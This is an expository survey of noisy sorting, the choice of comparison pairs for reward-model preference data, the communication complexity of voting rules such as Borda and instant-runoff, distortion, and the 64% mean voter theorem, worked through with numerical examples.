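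Their 2025 algorithm takes time of order n log n, the same as sorting without errors. It works for p below 1/4 if every pair has error rate p, and for p below 1/11 if p is only an upper bound on each pair's rate. The algorithm inserts items in batches, each doubling the length of the list, and corrects the order after each batch. It is not known whether an equally fast algorithm can work for every p below 1/2.

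Full rankings are much easier to work with than separate answers. In the Mallows model, a voter starts again whenever her answers contain a cycle. Braverman and Mossel show that, under this model, a single ranking puts every item within about log n places of its true position. Averaging each item's position over several voters reduces the error further. Throwing out cyclic answers made only a modest difference with three items, but with a long list it removes nearly all sets of answers that contain many errors.

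### When the pairs are chosen in advance

All the savings so far depend on choosing comparisons in response to earlier answers. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, asked what is possible when someone else has already collected N comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. If the better item wins each comparison with probability at least 1/2 + λ, the smallest number of reversed pairs that any method can guarantee on average is of the order of

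n³ / (N λ²),

up to a maximum of order n². Doubling the data halves the error. To get down to an error of order n, one needs of the order of n² comparisons, although a method that chose its own pairs would need only about n log n.

Choosing pairs at random is wasteful because most pairs are far apart in the ranking. With 10,000 random comparisons among 1,000 items, each item appears in about 20, and on average only one of those is against an item within 25 places of it. The other 19 show roughly where the item belongs but barely help to separate it from its neighbours.

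The method that achieves the optimal rate takes too long to compute, so Mao and colleagues also give a fast one. It first ranks items by their number of wins. If two items are far apart in that ranking, the method replaces their actual results with the win rate that the model predicts. This makes the scores more accurate, which decides the order of more pairs, and the process repeats for about log log n rounds. The method's error is larger than the optimum by a factor of order log n · log log n. The guarantee requires the same error rate for every pair and at least on the order of n log n comparisons. In simulations with up to 10,000 items and a tenth of all pairs compared, the number of reversed pairs grew almost in proportion to the number of items, as the theory predicts.

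### Unequal error rates, and finding only the best item

In some models, such as Bradley–Terry, the closer two items are, the more often comparisons get their order wrong. A method that must separate two almost equal items may then need an enormous number of comparisons, and it will never finish if they are exactly tied.

Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, therefore accept a ranking if no item would beat one placed above it with probability greater than 1/2 + ε. They let win rates differ from pair to pair and assume only two things about any items A, B and C in true order from best to worst. A's edge over C (its win rate minus one half) is at least the larger of A's edge over B and B's edge over C, and at most their sum. Bradley–Terry satisfies both conditions.

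Under these conditions, a full ranking takes of the order of n log n · (log log n)³/ε² comparisons, and no method can do better than n log n/ε². Finding only the best item, or one within ε of it, takes fewer comparisons. With an allowed failure probability of δ, the number is of the order of (n/ε²) · log(1/δ), which is proportional to the number of items.

The method is a knockout tournament. Each round pairs the remaining items at random, compares each pair many times and keeps the winners. Keeping a slightly worse item in one round is harmless, but small losses could add up over many rounds, so later rounds have to be more accurate. Apart from a slowly growing factor, the number of repeats per pair rises by about 59% from one round to the next, while the number of pairs halves, so the number of comparisons per round falls by about a fifth. The total over all rounds therefore remains a fixed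 multiple of the number in the first round.

These savings depend on the two conditions. Falahatgar and colleagues report that if win rates can take any values, finding the best item and ranking all the items both require on the order of n² comparisons. An algorithm then can't reliably use the result of one comparison to predict another, so it has to compare practically every pair.

### Choosing which pairs people judge

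Developers who train reward models usually collect comparisons between random pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared this with several other ways of choosing pairs. They simulated 100 items, each with a true value drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points. Ignoring ties, an item with a 100-point advantage had a 64% chance of winning. They scored each method by the correlation between its estimates and the true values.

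Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, works like a Swiss chess tournament, where players meet opponents with similar scores. After a random first round, it favours pairs for which P(1 − P) is large, where P is the estimated probability that the first item wins. P(1 − P) is largest when the items are evenly matched and close to zero when the result is almost certain.

In the first experiment, most methods used about 550 comparisons, while two others used all 4,950 pairs and reached a correlation of about 0.96. Among the methods with about 550 comparisons, only the full Swiss tournaments consistently beat Bradley–Terry with random pairs, and Swiss InfoGain also beat the two methods that used every pair.

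The second experiment varied the budget from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, with 100 random runs. Swiss InfoGain used just under 2,500 comparisons, about 86% fewer than the more than 17,500 that Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed to overtake it. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say that Swiss InfoGain uses nine times less data than comparing every pair, which would mean about 550 comparisons, but in their second experiment it used closer to half as many comparisons as comparing every pair. Above about 15,000 comparisons, repeatedly comparing every pair and counting wins did best.

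These simulations involved no people, and no reward model had to generalise from the 100 items to new ones. Two experiments with language models had different results. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated answers with 30 models and chose one pair per prompt for a judge to compare. Their best methods matched or beat fixed ways of choosing pairs while using as little as a sixth of the annotated data. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that selecting pairs gave almost no gain in win rate over random pairs and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long, though it protected one small model from occasional collapses in its general abilities.

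One possible reason for the difference is that Melikidze and colleagues had more varied answers to choose from. Their answers came from both strong and weak models, while Oh and colleagues took all their candidates from the model they were training. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. AI judges supplied the comparisons in both experiments, so neither measured how much human effort the methods would save.

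Researchers also disagree about which pairs are worth comparing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties, as Swiss InfoGain does, because their outcome is the most uncertain. The best methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead select pairs with large differences in quality. Near-ties make sense when the goal is a precise ranking, but for training a model they may be less useful than clear contrasts because their answers are close to coin tosses.

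All the ranking methods in this part of the field assume that a single true order exists and that wrong answers are accidents. When people disagree about the order itself, they may remain evenly split on a pair no matter how many are asked, and a method that selects uncertain pairs will keep using comparisons on that pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes designs that also choose which annotators to ask, based on how closely each one's answers follow the common scores. Such a design could end up rarely consulting people with minority tastes.

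If one of the five voters in the running example is chosen at random to make each comparison, A beats B 60% of the time. A sorting method would treat the other 40% as errors, and with enough repeats it would report A, B, C with near certainty. That is the majority's order, but the near certainty does not show whether the two dissenters are mistaken.

When majorities form a cycle, there is no order to find. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the three items enter a knockout tournament in which one sits out the first round. The item that sits out wins, however many times the organisers repeat each comparison. If A sits out, for example, B beats C and then loses to A.

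Choosing pairs adaptively can also change the winner when there is no cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, A and B are the most closely matched of the original five voters' items, so a rule that favours close matches would compare them most often. Enough extra comparisons of A with B move A ahead of B even though no voter has changed their mind, as the previous section showed.

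## How much voters must communicate under each voting rule

In the running example, three of the five voters rank A first and two rank B first. These first choices are enough to show that A wins under plurality voting. They are also enough under Copeland's rule, because an item that a majority ranks first beats every other item head to head. Borda's rule needs more information, because its winner also depends on whether the two voters who favour B rank A second or last.

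The communication complexity of a voting rule measures how much voters have to report. A protocol is a plan for questioning them, in which each question can depend on earlier answers. Each protocol is measured by the most bits the voters could have to send, over all possible rankings. The rule's communication complexity is the smallest such number among protocols that always find the winner. Messages to the voters are not counted. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) explain in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* that this is because the burden of communication falls on the voters, while the central authority is typically a computer. Voters here know their own rankings and report them without error, so no question needs to be repeated.

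One bit can answer one yes-or-no question. A voter needs 3 bits to name one of 8 candidates and about 15.3 bits to rank all 8, because there are 40,320 possible rankings. With m candidates, naming one takes log₂ m bits and ranking them all takes log₂(m!) bits, which grows in proportion to m log m.

With n voters and m candidates, no rule requires more than the order of nm log m bits of communication, because every voter can send a full ranking. This upper bound holds even for Kemeny's rule, whose winner is hard to compute from the votes. Borda scores are easy to add up, but any protocol for finding the exact Borda winner needs at least a constant fraction of this upper bound.

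### From plurality to Borda

*Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) determined how much voters must communicate under most of the familiar voting rules. The table adds the 2026 result for instant-runoff voting (the single transferable vote with one winner), which transfers each eliminated candidate's ballots to those voters' next remaining choices. A voting tree is a knockout tournament in which a majority vote decides each contest.

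| Rule | Total bits, up to a constant factor | Bits per voter with 1,000 candidates, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality with runoff | n log m | 10 |
| Instant-runoff voting | n (log m)² | 100 |
| Voting trees, Bucklin | nm | 1,000 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | nm log m | 10,000 |

These figures are for finding the winner. Finding the group's full ranking takes at least as much communication, because the ranking also identifies the winner. Under Borda's rule it takes no more, apart from a constant factor, because finding the winner alone already requires the maximum.

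Any protocol that correctly computes a rule's winner gives an upper bound on the number of bits voters must send under that rule. For plurality with runoff, each voter names her favourite and then sends one more bit to choose between the two leaders. A voting tree with m candidates has m − 1 contests, and each voter sends one bit per contest.

Bucklin's rule keeps adding lower places until some candidate has a majority, so asking voters for one place at a time would take a lot of communication if many places were needed. Frank (2011), in *Information and Representation in Computational Social Choice*, describes a more efficient method by Conitzer and Sandholm, which finds the stopping point by repeated halving. Each voter first marks which candidates are in the top half of her ranking, which takes m bits for m candidates. If some candidate is in the top half for a majority of voters, the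 count stops in that half; otherwise it stops in the lower half. Each voter then splits only the relevant half into two quarters, which takes m/2 bits, and so on. The total is m + m/2 + m/4 + …, which is less than 2m. For 1,000 candidates, that is under 2,000 bits per voter, compared with about 8,530 for a full ranking.

In instant-runoff voting, every voter first names a favourite. After each elimination, only the eliminated candidate's supporters name a new one. When j candidates remain, the weakest is supported by at most 1/j of the voters. With 1,000 candidates, the average voter therefore names at most 1 + 1/1000 + 1/999 + … + 1/3 candidates, or about seven, which takes about 70 bits. A voter whose favourites keep losing may have to answer far more often. Frank mentions privacy as another advantage of asking in stages, since many voters never reveal most of their ranking.

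### Why no cheaper protocol exists

A lower bound has to cover every possible protocol, including those nobody has thought of. Conitzer and Sandholm used a standard technique called a fooling set:

1. Collect profiles that all have the same winner, say A.
2. Choose them so that any two, P and Q, can be mixed to make A lose. A mixture takes each voter's ballot from either P or Q.
3. Suppose that some protocol produced the same sequence of answers for P and for Q. It would then produce that sequence for the mixture too. A voter knows only her own ballot and the answers so far, so at each step she answers as she would have in the profile her ballot came from, and both profiles give the same answer at that step.
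4. The authority would therefore wrongly announce A for the mixture. To avoid this, every profile in the set needs its own sequence of answers. Since k bits allow at most 2ᵏ sequences, a set of F profiles requires at least log F bits.

De Panafieu and colleagues illustrate this with an instant-runoff election that has six voters and three candidates, here called A, B and C. When candidates tie for last place, the one latest in the alphabet drops out. If each of the six possible rankings appears once, every candidate has two first places, so C drops out. One of C's ballots passes to A and the other to B. A and B then tie 3–3, so B drops out and A wins.

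The order of the last two candidates on ballots that start with A or B did not affect the count. De Panafieu and colleagues fill in those places to favour C, which gives two ballots A, C, B, two ballots B, C, A, and one each of C, A, B and C, B, A. A still wins in the same way, no matter which voter casts which ballot. The fooling set contains all 6!/(2! · 2!) = 180 ways of assigning these six ballots to the six voters.

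Two of the 180 assignments, P and Q, differ only in the ballots of voters 4 and 5:

| Voter | P | Q | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 2 | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, A, B (from Q) |
| 5 | C, A, B | B, C, A | C, A, B (from P) |
| 6 | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A |

In the mixture, B is ranked first on only one ballot and is eliminated in the first round. That ballot transfers to C, who beats A 4–2. Any two of the 180 assignments have a mixture that A loses, so every protocol needs at least log₂ 180 ≈ 7.5 bits, which rounds up to 8.

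The staged protocol uses up to 14 bits here, two for each first choice and one for each of at most two second choices. De Panafieu and colleagues leave open exactly how many bits such small elections require, but they close the gap between the upper and lower bounds for large ones. With n voters, m candidates and every ranking equally common, the same construction gives a fooling set whose size has a logarithm that grows as n (log m)², matching the protocol. Conitzer and Sandholm had proved a lower bound of only n log m, so for two decades a method that used far fewer bits remained possible.

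The new bound holds for any way of breaking ties, and also when the rule elects a fixed number of candidates instead of one. De Panafieu and colleagues conclude that online voting platforms should now adopt the staged protocol. However, voters have to stay connected or come back when asked, which the researchers consider unrealistic for large political elections. The usual alternative is to let voters rank only their top few candidates, but this can change the winner.

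Conitzer and Sandholm's lower bounds hold even for nondeterministic protocols. Roughly, this means that someone who guessed the right winner would still need that many bits to prove it.

### Candidates on a line

Instant-runoff voting requires less communication if preferences are single-peaked along a line that the authority knows. When a candidate drops out, each supporter's next choice is the nearest remaining candidate on the left or on the right, so the supporter can report it with one bit. De Panafieu and colleagues show that the total communication falls to the order of n log m, the same as for plurality.

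In their example, 18 voters choose among five candidates, numbered 0 to 4 along the line. Each voter uses 3 bits to name a favourite, which makes 54 bits in all. Candidate 1 drops out first, and two supporters send one bit each. Candidate 4 drops out next, and nobody sends anything because an end candidate has a neighbour on only one side. Then candidate 2 drops out, and five supporters send one bit each. Candidate 3 wins after a total of 61 bits.

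The extra seven bits change the winner from candidate 2, the Condorcet winner, to someone else. Candidate 2 is the median voter's favourite and beats every other candidate head-to-head, including candidate 3 by 11–7. The 54 bits of first choices are enough to find the median, so on a known line, finding the Condorcet winner takes less communication than finding the instant-runoff winner. When the line is not known, Copeland's rule is among the rules that require the most communication.

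Counting bits can also understate the effort of voting. Suppose 10,000 residents each propose a city budget. Naming a favourite takes only 13.3 bits, but a resident would have to read 10,000 proposals first. Goel and Lee (2012), in *Triadic Consensus*, designed a method that asks only for pairwise comparisons and doesn't need to know how the proposals are ordered on a line. It draws three balls at random from an urn of balls labelled with the participants' names, and each of the three participants votes between the other two's proposals. If preferences are single-peaked, the middle proposal gets two votes, because both outer participants prefer it to the one at the far end. All three balls are then relabelled with the winner's name and returned to the urn, and the process repeats until only one name is left.

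Goel and Lee calculate that 10,000 participants would make an average of 177 comparisons each, and that the winner would be within 50 places of the median with 95% probability. Each participant would communicate about thirteen times as many bits as they would by naming a favourite, but would read far less.

### Accepting a nearly best winner

Service and Adams (2012), in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, noticed that Conitzer and Sandholm's fooling sets for Borda, Copeland and Bucklin consist of elections in which the winner leads by only a few points. This suggests that voters could communicate fewer bits if a candidate with nearly the highest score were acceptable. In the running example, A has 86% of B's Borda score, so a rule that allows a 15% shortfall could choose either.

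Their protocol for Borda's rule divides each voter's ranking into k equal blocks, and the voter reports only which block each candidate is in. This gives every candidate a highest and a lowest possible score, and the authority picks the candidate whose highest possible score is largest. Forty blocks are enough to guarantee that this candidate gets at least 90% of the best score. With m candidates, one voter's answers leave a candidate's score uncertain by at most m/40 points, while the true winner averages at least (m − 1)/2 points per voter.

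Reporting which of 40 blocks a candidate falls in takes 6 bits, however many candidates there are. With 1,000 candidates, each voter sends 6,000 bits instead of the 8,530 needed for a full ranking, a saving that hardly justifies the approximation. With a million candidates, each voter sends 6 million bits instead of 18.5 million. Approximation removes the factor of log m but not the factor of m. Service and Adams prove that any guarantee above about 71% of the best Borda score still requires on the order of nm bits.

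Approximation saves even less communication under Bucklin's rule. Guaranteeing a score within any fixed multiple of the best Bucklin score requires on the order of nm bits, as does finding the exact winner. For Copeland's rule, Service and Adams prove a similar lower bound for good approximations but do not know whether a protocol can match it.

A high score is only a proxy for what voters want. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues studied how well a group can choose with a given number of bits per voter, without limiting themselves to particular voting rules. They assume that each voter assigns every candidate a value of at least 0 and that each voter's values add up to 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest total value any candidate has to the total value of the candidate the method chooses.

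Plurality's distortion is of the order of m². In an example with ten candidates, just over a tenth of voters rank A first but value all ten equally, at 0.1 each. The other voters value A at 0, and their first-place votes are split equally among the other nine candidates. Of these voters, those who rank B first value B at 1, and those who rank someone else first split their value almost evenly between that candidate and B. A wins with an average value of about 0.01 per voter, while B's average is about 0.51.

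Full rankings take many more bits, but no deterministic rule based on them achieves a distortion below the order of m², where m is the number of candidates. Picking a candidate at random, without asking any voters, achieves an expected distortion of m. A ranking can't show how much a voter prefers one candidate to the next, so the extra bits describe details that may not matter.

Mandal and colleagues therefore ask voters for their favourites and a rough value for each. If voters add one bit to a plurality vote to report whether their favourite's value is in a lower or a higher range, the distortion falls from the order of m² to the order of m^1.5. If they instead give a rough value for every candidate, the distortion stays below a constant, and each voter sends of the order of m log log m bits, fewer than a full ranking requires.

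With 1,000 candidates, for example, eleven ranges are enough. Each range except the lowest ends at about four times its starting value. The chosen candidate then has at least roughly a quarter of the highest possible total. Choosing among eleven ranges takes about 3.5 bits per candidate, or 3,500 bits in all. Coarse ratings therefore take fewer bits than a ranking and are more useful for this purpose, provided that people can put their values on a common scale.

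The lower bounds are close. Achieving a distortion of d requires on the order of m/d² bits per voter if the question is fixed, and m/d³ if the method picks it at random. Random questions therefore can't reduce communication much when the target distortion is a small constant.

Structure in the preferences can change these results considerably. In *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019), Kempe models voters and candidates as points in a common space, where voters prefer closer candidates. In this setting, Copeland's rule uses only rankings to choose a candidate whose total distance from the voters is at most five times the minimum, while plurality does not guarantee this.

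### One comparison from each annotator

An annotator who compares two chatbot answers sends one bit. Finding the exact Borda or Copeland winner among m answers requires on the order of m log m bits per person in the worst case, so one comparison from each annotator is not enough when m is large. This conclusion is an inference from the definitions in the works above, none of which applies its bounds to annotators who each give one comparison, although Mandal and colleagues mention AI systems that aggregate people's opinions as a reason for their work.

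The bounds apply to protocols that always find the exact winner, however close the contest. Someone who can accept a small chance of a small error can sample instead. An item's average Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random other item. If a large population splits in the same proportions as the five voters, the averages are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. To estimate B's average, one can ask randomly chosen annotators to compare B with either A or C, chosen by coin toss. After 1,000 answers, the estimate will be within about three percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, whether the population is ten thousand or a billion.

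Each comparison counts towards both items' scores, so with 1,000 items, half a million annotators giving one answer each could supply 1,000 answers per item. Many items would probably have scores too close to separate. This would therefore identify a good item, but not necessarily the best one.

*Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, which comes closest to this argument, shows that short votes can give very low distortion if voters choose their votes at random with probabilities based on their values, especially when voters far outnumber the alternatives. For example, if each voter names an item with probability equal to the value she places on it, an item's expected number of votes equals its total value. Mandal and colleagues' lower bounds don't rule this out, because they were proved for voters whose values fully determine their answers and who all get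 the same question. Annotators usually get different questions, which makes sampling possible.

Sampling works less well for Copeland's rule. It can estimate the share of people who prefer A to B, but the rule depends on whether that share is above or below 50%. A single narrow contest can decide the winner, and if the true split is 51–49, it takes about 10,000 comparisons of that pair to identify the majority with 95% confidence.

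Plurality requires the least communication of any rule in the table, but it may be impossible to apply to such data. As the opposite rankings in the first section showed, every pair can split 50–50 both when nobody ranks A first and when nobody ranks B first. Single comparisons cannot distinguish these cases, however many are collected, because they do not show which judgements came from the same person. A later section explains what a second comparison from each annotator adds.

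## The mean voter theorem

When voters differ only in where they stand on a single line, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. With two or more dimensions, there is usually no such winner. Suppose three residents are deciding how much their town should spend on parks and on libraries. Each prefers budgets closer to their own ideal, and the three ideals form an equilateral triangle. Moving a budget straight towards one side of the triangle brings it closer to the ideals of the two residents at the ends of that side, so both prefer the new budget. Every budget therefore loses to some other budget by at least 2–1.

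A series of votes can even move the budget far from every resident's ideal. Suppose the budget starts at the centre of the triangle, and each proposal is almost the mirror image of the current budget in one of the sides, taking the three sides in turn. The residents at the ends of that side are equally far from the current budget and its exact mirror image, so both prefer a proposal that stops slightly short of the image. After six such votes, the distance from the budget to the nearest resident's ideal has grown from about 0.6 to 2.5 side lengths. In the late 1970s Linda Cohen, Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved that when majority rule has no winner in several dimensions, its cycles almost always run through the whole space.

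Charles Plott showed in 1967 that the exceptions require a special arrangement of voters' preferences. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, restate his condition for smooth preferences and a finite number of voters, at most one of whom has the proposed winner as her ideal. The proposed winner is then unbeaten by any nearby alternative if and only if the other voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move away from it in opposite directions.

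For example, if one voter is at the centre of a compass and four others are one unit to the north, south, east and west, the centre wins because any move away from it benefits at most one voter from each opposite pair. If the eastern voter shifts a tenth of a unit north, she is no longer directly opposite the western voter. The centre then no longer wins, because a short move almost due north but slightly west benefits the northern, eastern and western voters. By Plott's condition, no other point wins either.

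McKelvey and colleagues extended the condition to a continuous distribution of voters and concluded that a winner would still be rare. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, had already found that the known conditions for avoiding cycles fail when voters' tastes differ even modestly.

One remedy is to require a larger majority to replace the status quo. Slutsky (1979), in *Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting*, extended Plott's conditions to majorities of other sizes. In the same year, Joseph Greenberg showed that some point in n dimensions is always safe if a challenger needs more than n/(n + 1) of the votes, and that no lower threshold is always enough (Crès and Ünver, 2005, *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*). The worst case is the n-dimensional version of the triangle, where n of the n + 1 voters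 can always agree on a change. The threshold is two thirds for two issues and 91% for ten. Election platforms often cover dozens of issues, so Greenberg's guarantee would then require near-unanimity.

### Voters on either side of a plane

The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff (1988) found in *On 64%-Majority Rule* that a threshold of 64% works in any number of dimensions, provided that voters are similar enough. They call this similarity social consensus, and it restricts both individual preferences and their distribution across the population.

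The restriction on individuals is that utility must be linear in a voter's parameters. Each voter has a list of n numbers, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), such as the weights she puts on a restaurant's comfort, quiet and spiciness. Her utility from item x is

u(a, x) = a · t(x) + c(x),

where t(x) lists the item's features and c(x) is a part of its value that is the same for everyone. She prefers x to y when

a · (t(x) − t(y)) + c(x) − c(y) > 0.

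For a given x and y, this inequality is linear in a. In the space of possible parameters, the voters who prefer x therefore fill one side of a plane, and those who prefer y fill the other. Mathematicians call each side a half-space. (With two parameters the plane is a line, and with more than three it is a hyperplane.)

Preferences based on distance also fit this form. If a is a voter's ideal budget, her utility from budget x can be minus the squared distance from a to x, which expands to 2a · x − |x|² − |a|². The last term is the same for every budget, so it doesn't affect her ranking, and the rest is linear in a. The plane halfway between two budgets separates their supporters.

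The restriction on the population concerns the density f of voters' parameters. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, relaxed their original conditions considerably, and the simplest case they cover is a log-concave density. This means that for any two points a and b, and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≥ f(a)^λ · f(b)^(1−λ).

For example, the density halfway between two points must be at least the geometric mean of the densities at those points. Normal and exponential distributions satisfy this condition, as does a uniform distribution over any region without dents or holes. A distribution with two clusters of voters separated by an empty gap violates it.

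Let ā be the average of all voters' parameters, and call a voter with parameters ā the mean voter, whether or not such a person exists. If the density is log-concave and the mean voter likes x at least as much as y, then at least 1/e of all voters (about 36.8%) do too. At most 1 − 1/e (about 63.2%) can prefer y, so no challenger can beat the mean voter's favourite if it needs 64% of the vote.

The theorem assumes a continuous spread of voters. In a small group, the share voting against the average ideal can exceed the limit. The average ideal of the three residents is the centre of the triangle, which loses with two thirds of the vote against it.

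### Why at least 1/e of voters agree

The worst case is a mean voter who is indifferent between x and y, so that the plane passes through ā. If she strictly prefers x, the plane lies further towards the supporters of y, and more voters are on her side. Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues (2025), in *Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures*, give a short proof for the case where the plane passes through the average:

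1. Give each voter a position r, measured at right angles to the plane and increasing towards the side that prefers y. Let G(r) be the share of voters at or below position r. If r̄ is the average position, the share who like x at least as much as y is G(r̄).
2. Because the density is log-concave, log G is a concave function.
3. The value of a concave function at an average is at least the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). So log G(r̄) is at least the average of log G(r) over all voters.
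4. G(r) is a voter's rank in the population, as a fraction, so across all voters it is uniform between 0 and 1. The average of log G(r) is therefore ∫₀¹ log t dt = −1.
5. It follows that log G(r̄) ≥ −1, and so G(r̄) ≥ 1/e.

The second step needs a theorem that András Prékopa and Christer Borell developed in the early 1970s. Take two regions S and T, and form a third region from all the points that lie a fraction λ of the way from a point in S to a point in T. If the density is log-concave, the third region's share of the voters is at least

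share(S)^(1−λ) · share(T)^λ.

Let S contain everyone at or below position r, and T everyone at or below position s. The third region then contains everyone at or below (1 − λ)r + λs. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that log G is concave. By the Prékopa–Borell theorem, one condition on the density is therefore enough to establish this for half-spaces in any direction and any number of dimensions, which is why 1/e doesn't depend on n.

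The proof applies to every pair in the mean voter's ranking, because it doesn't require x to be her favourite. Whenever more than 63.2% of voters prefer one item to another, she does too. Since her ranking contains no cycle, majorities of that size can't form one. They can if preferences are unrestricted. For example, ten voters can produce a cycle of ten items in which every majority is 90%. As Caplin and Nalebuff pointed out in 1988, only a unanimity rule excludes cycles in general. The mean voter's ranking respects a unanimous preference however the parameters are distributed, because if every voter lies on one side of a plane, so does their average.

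The theorem doesn't guarantee that the mean voter sides with a smaller majority, such as the 3–2 majority for A over B in the running example. Suppose the five voters are friends choosing a restaurant along a road. The three who rank A over B over C live at point 0, and the two who rank B over C over A live at point 1, so the mean voter is at 0.4. If A is at 0, B at 0.7 and C at 1.4, the mean voter's ranking is B, A, C. If B is instead at 0.9 and C at 1.8, the mean voter's ranking is A, B, C. Each friend's ranking is the same in both cases.

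The mean voter's ranking also reflects how strongly people feel. Because utility is linear in the parameters, her utility from an item equals the average of all voters' utilities from it. Her ranking is therefore the ranking by average utility, provided that the utilities share a common scale. So when the density of voters' parameters is log-concave, at most 63.2% of voters prefer any other item to the one with the highest average utility.

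### How large the opposition can be

The table shows the largest majority that can oppose the mean voter's choice, next to Greenberg's threshold for arbitrary distributions.

| Dimensions | Greenberg's threshold | Mean voter, uniform density | Mean voter, any log-concave density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% (5/9) | 63.2% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% (37/64) | 63.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
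| Limit | 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The uniform column comes from Branko Grünbaum's theorem that any plane through the centre of mass of a convex body in n dimensions leaves at least (n/(n + 1))ⁿ of its volume on each side. In two dimensions the worst shape is a triangle. A line through its centre of mass, parallel to one side, cuts off a smaller triangle with two thirds of the height and therefore 4/9 of the area. The other 5/9 of the voters are on the other side of the line.

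An exponential distribution reaches the limit of 63.2% even in one dimension. Suppose the density of voters who want to spend r on a project is e^(−r), for r ≥ 0. The mean voter wants to spend 1, but 1 − 1/e of voters want to spend less, so a budget just below 1 wins almost 63.2% of the vote against a budget of 1. No budget beats the median voter's choice, about 0.69, so in one dimension the median voter is a better guide than the mean voter to what a majority will accept.

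Fradelizi and colleagues show that among log-concave distributions, only those that are exponential in some direction reach the limit, so most have a smaller worst case. Under a normal distribution, every plane through the mean has half the voters on each side, so the mean voter's favourite can't lose. If the population is normally distributed but only the half on one side of some plane turns out to vote, the Gaussian version of the inequality limits the opposition to 57.5%.

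The guarantee weakens when a few voters have extreme parameters. Suppose the share of voters above r is 1/(1 + r)², which falls more slowly than an exponential. The average is again 1, but only a quarter of voters lie above it, so 75% can oppose the mean voter. Fradelizi and colleagues prove that with even heavier tails, the share on one side of the average can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### When voters fall into two camps

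The guarantee also fails when voters are polarised. If 70% of voters have their ideal at 0 and 30% at 1, the mean voter is at 0.3, and her favourite loses to 0 by 70% to 30%. The loss approaches unanimity as the majority camp's share approaches 100%.

Real camps have some spread, so suppose both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that one still contains 70% of the voters and the other 30%. The table shows how many voters lie on the larger camp's side of the mean. These voters form the largest majority that can oppose the mean voter's favourite.

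| Distance between camps, in standard deviations | Largest opposing majority |
|---|---|
| 2 | 53% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 70% |

The combined distribution stops being log-concave when the distance exceeds 2, but the opposition doesn't pass 63.2% until the distance is about 4.3. Log-concavity guarantees the bound, but the bound can also hold without it, as it does here when the split is mild.

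The mean isn't necessarily a bad compromise just because 70% of voters vote against it. If the camps are at exactly 0 and 1, the average squared distance from voters' ideals is 0.21 for the mean voter's favourite and 0.30 for the majority's. Moving from 0 to 0.3 raises each majority voter's squared distance by 0.09 and lowers each minority voter's by 0.51. Whether the majority should accept that exchange depends on the stakes, as discussed in the first section, and can't be determined from the distances alone.

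The point of greatest Tukey depth is a safer choice than the mean if the only aim is to avoid large opposing majorities. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of voters on either side of any plane through it, counting those on the plane. *Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth* (2019) describes a majority winner as a point whose depth is half the electorate, and notes that any distribution in n dimensions has a "centerpoint" with a depth of at least 1/(n + 1) of the voters. In the 70–30 example, the deepest point is 0. The ranking of a voter at the deepest point has the same kind of pair-by-pair protection as the mean voter's, and that protection is never weaker. But the deepest point is difficult to find in many dimensions, while the mean is easy to compute.

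### What a 64% rule would do

Unlike majority rule, a 64% rule does not treat options equally, because it keeps the status quo even when 63% prefer a particular alternative. Crès and Ünver report wide agreement that the best threshold is the lowest one that secures a stable outcome, because it is the least conservative. By that standard, 64% is higher than many populations need, because it is a worst-case figure.

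Voting also may not reach the mean voter's favourite, even if no alternative can beat it. If voters' ideals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every status quo from 0.36 to 0.64 is unbeatable under a 64% rule. The mean voter's favourite is 0.5, but a group that starts at 0.4 will stay there. The theorem is therefore a better argument for choosing the mean voter's favourite directly than for expecting a supermajority vote to lead to it.

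Crès and Ünver ask why constitutions and company charters rarely require majorities above 70%, even though Greenberg's worst case needs a majority of nearly 100%. Part of their answer is that ideology ties candidates' positions on many issues together, so the platforms on offer lie in a space with few dimensions. They cite work by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, in which two dimensions accounted for more than 80% of the variation in votes on most issues in every US Congress but one.

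Crès and Ünver start with Greenberg's worst case and choose the low-dimensional space at random, with every orientation equally likely. Voters then judge platforms by their distance from the projection of their ideals onto that space. As the number of issues grows, these projected ideals almost surely become symmetric around their mean. The mean voter's favourite then becomes stable under ordinary 50% majority rule, a large improvement on 64%. But the random orientation is a strong assumption. Parties have reasons to link issues in ways that divide voters, and in a space chosen for that purpose, voters could form two separate camps.

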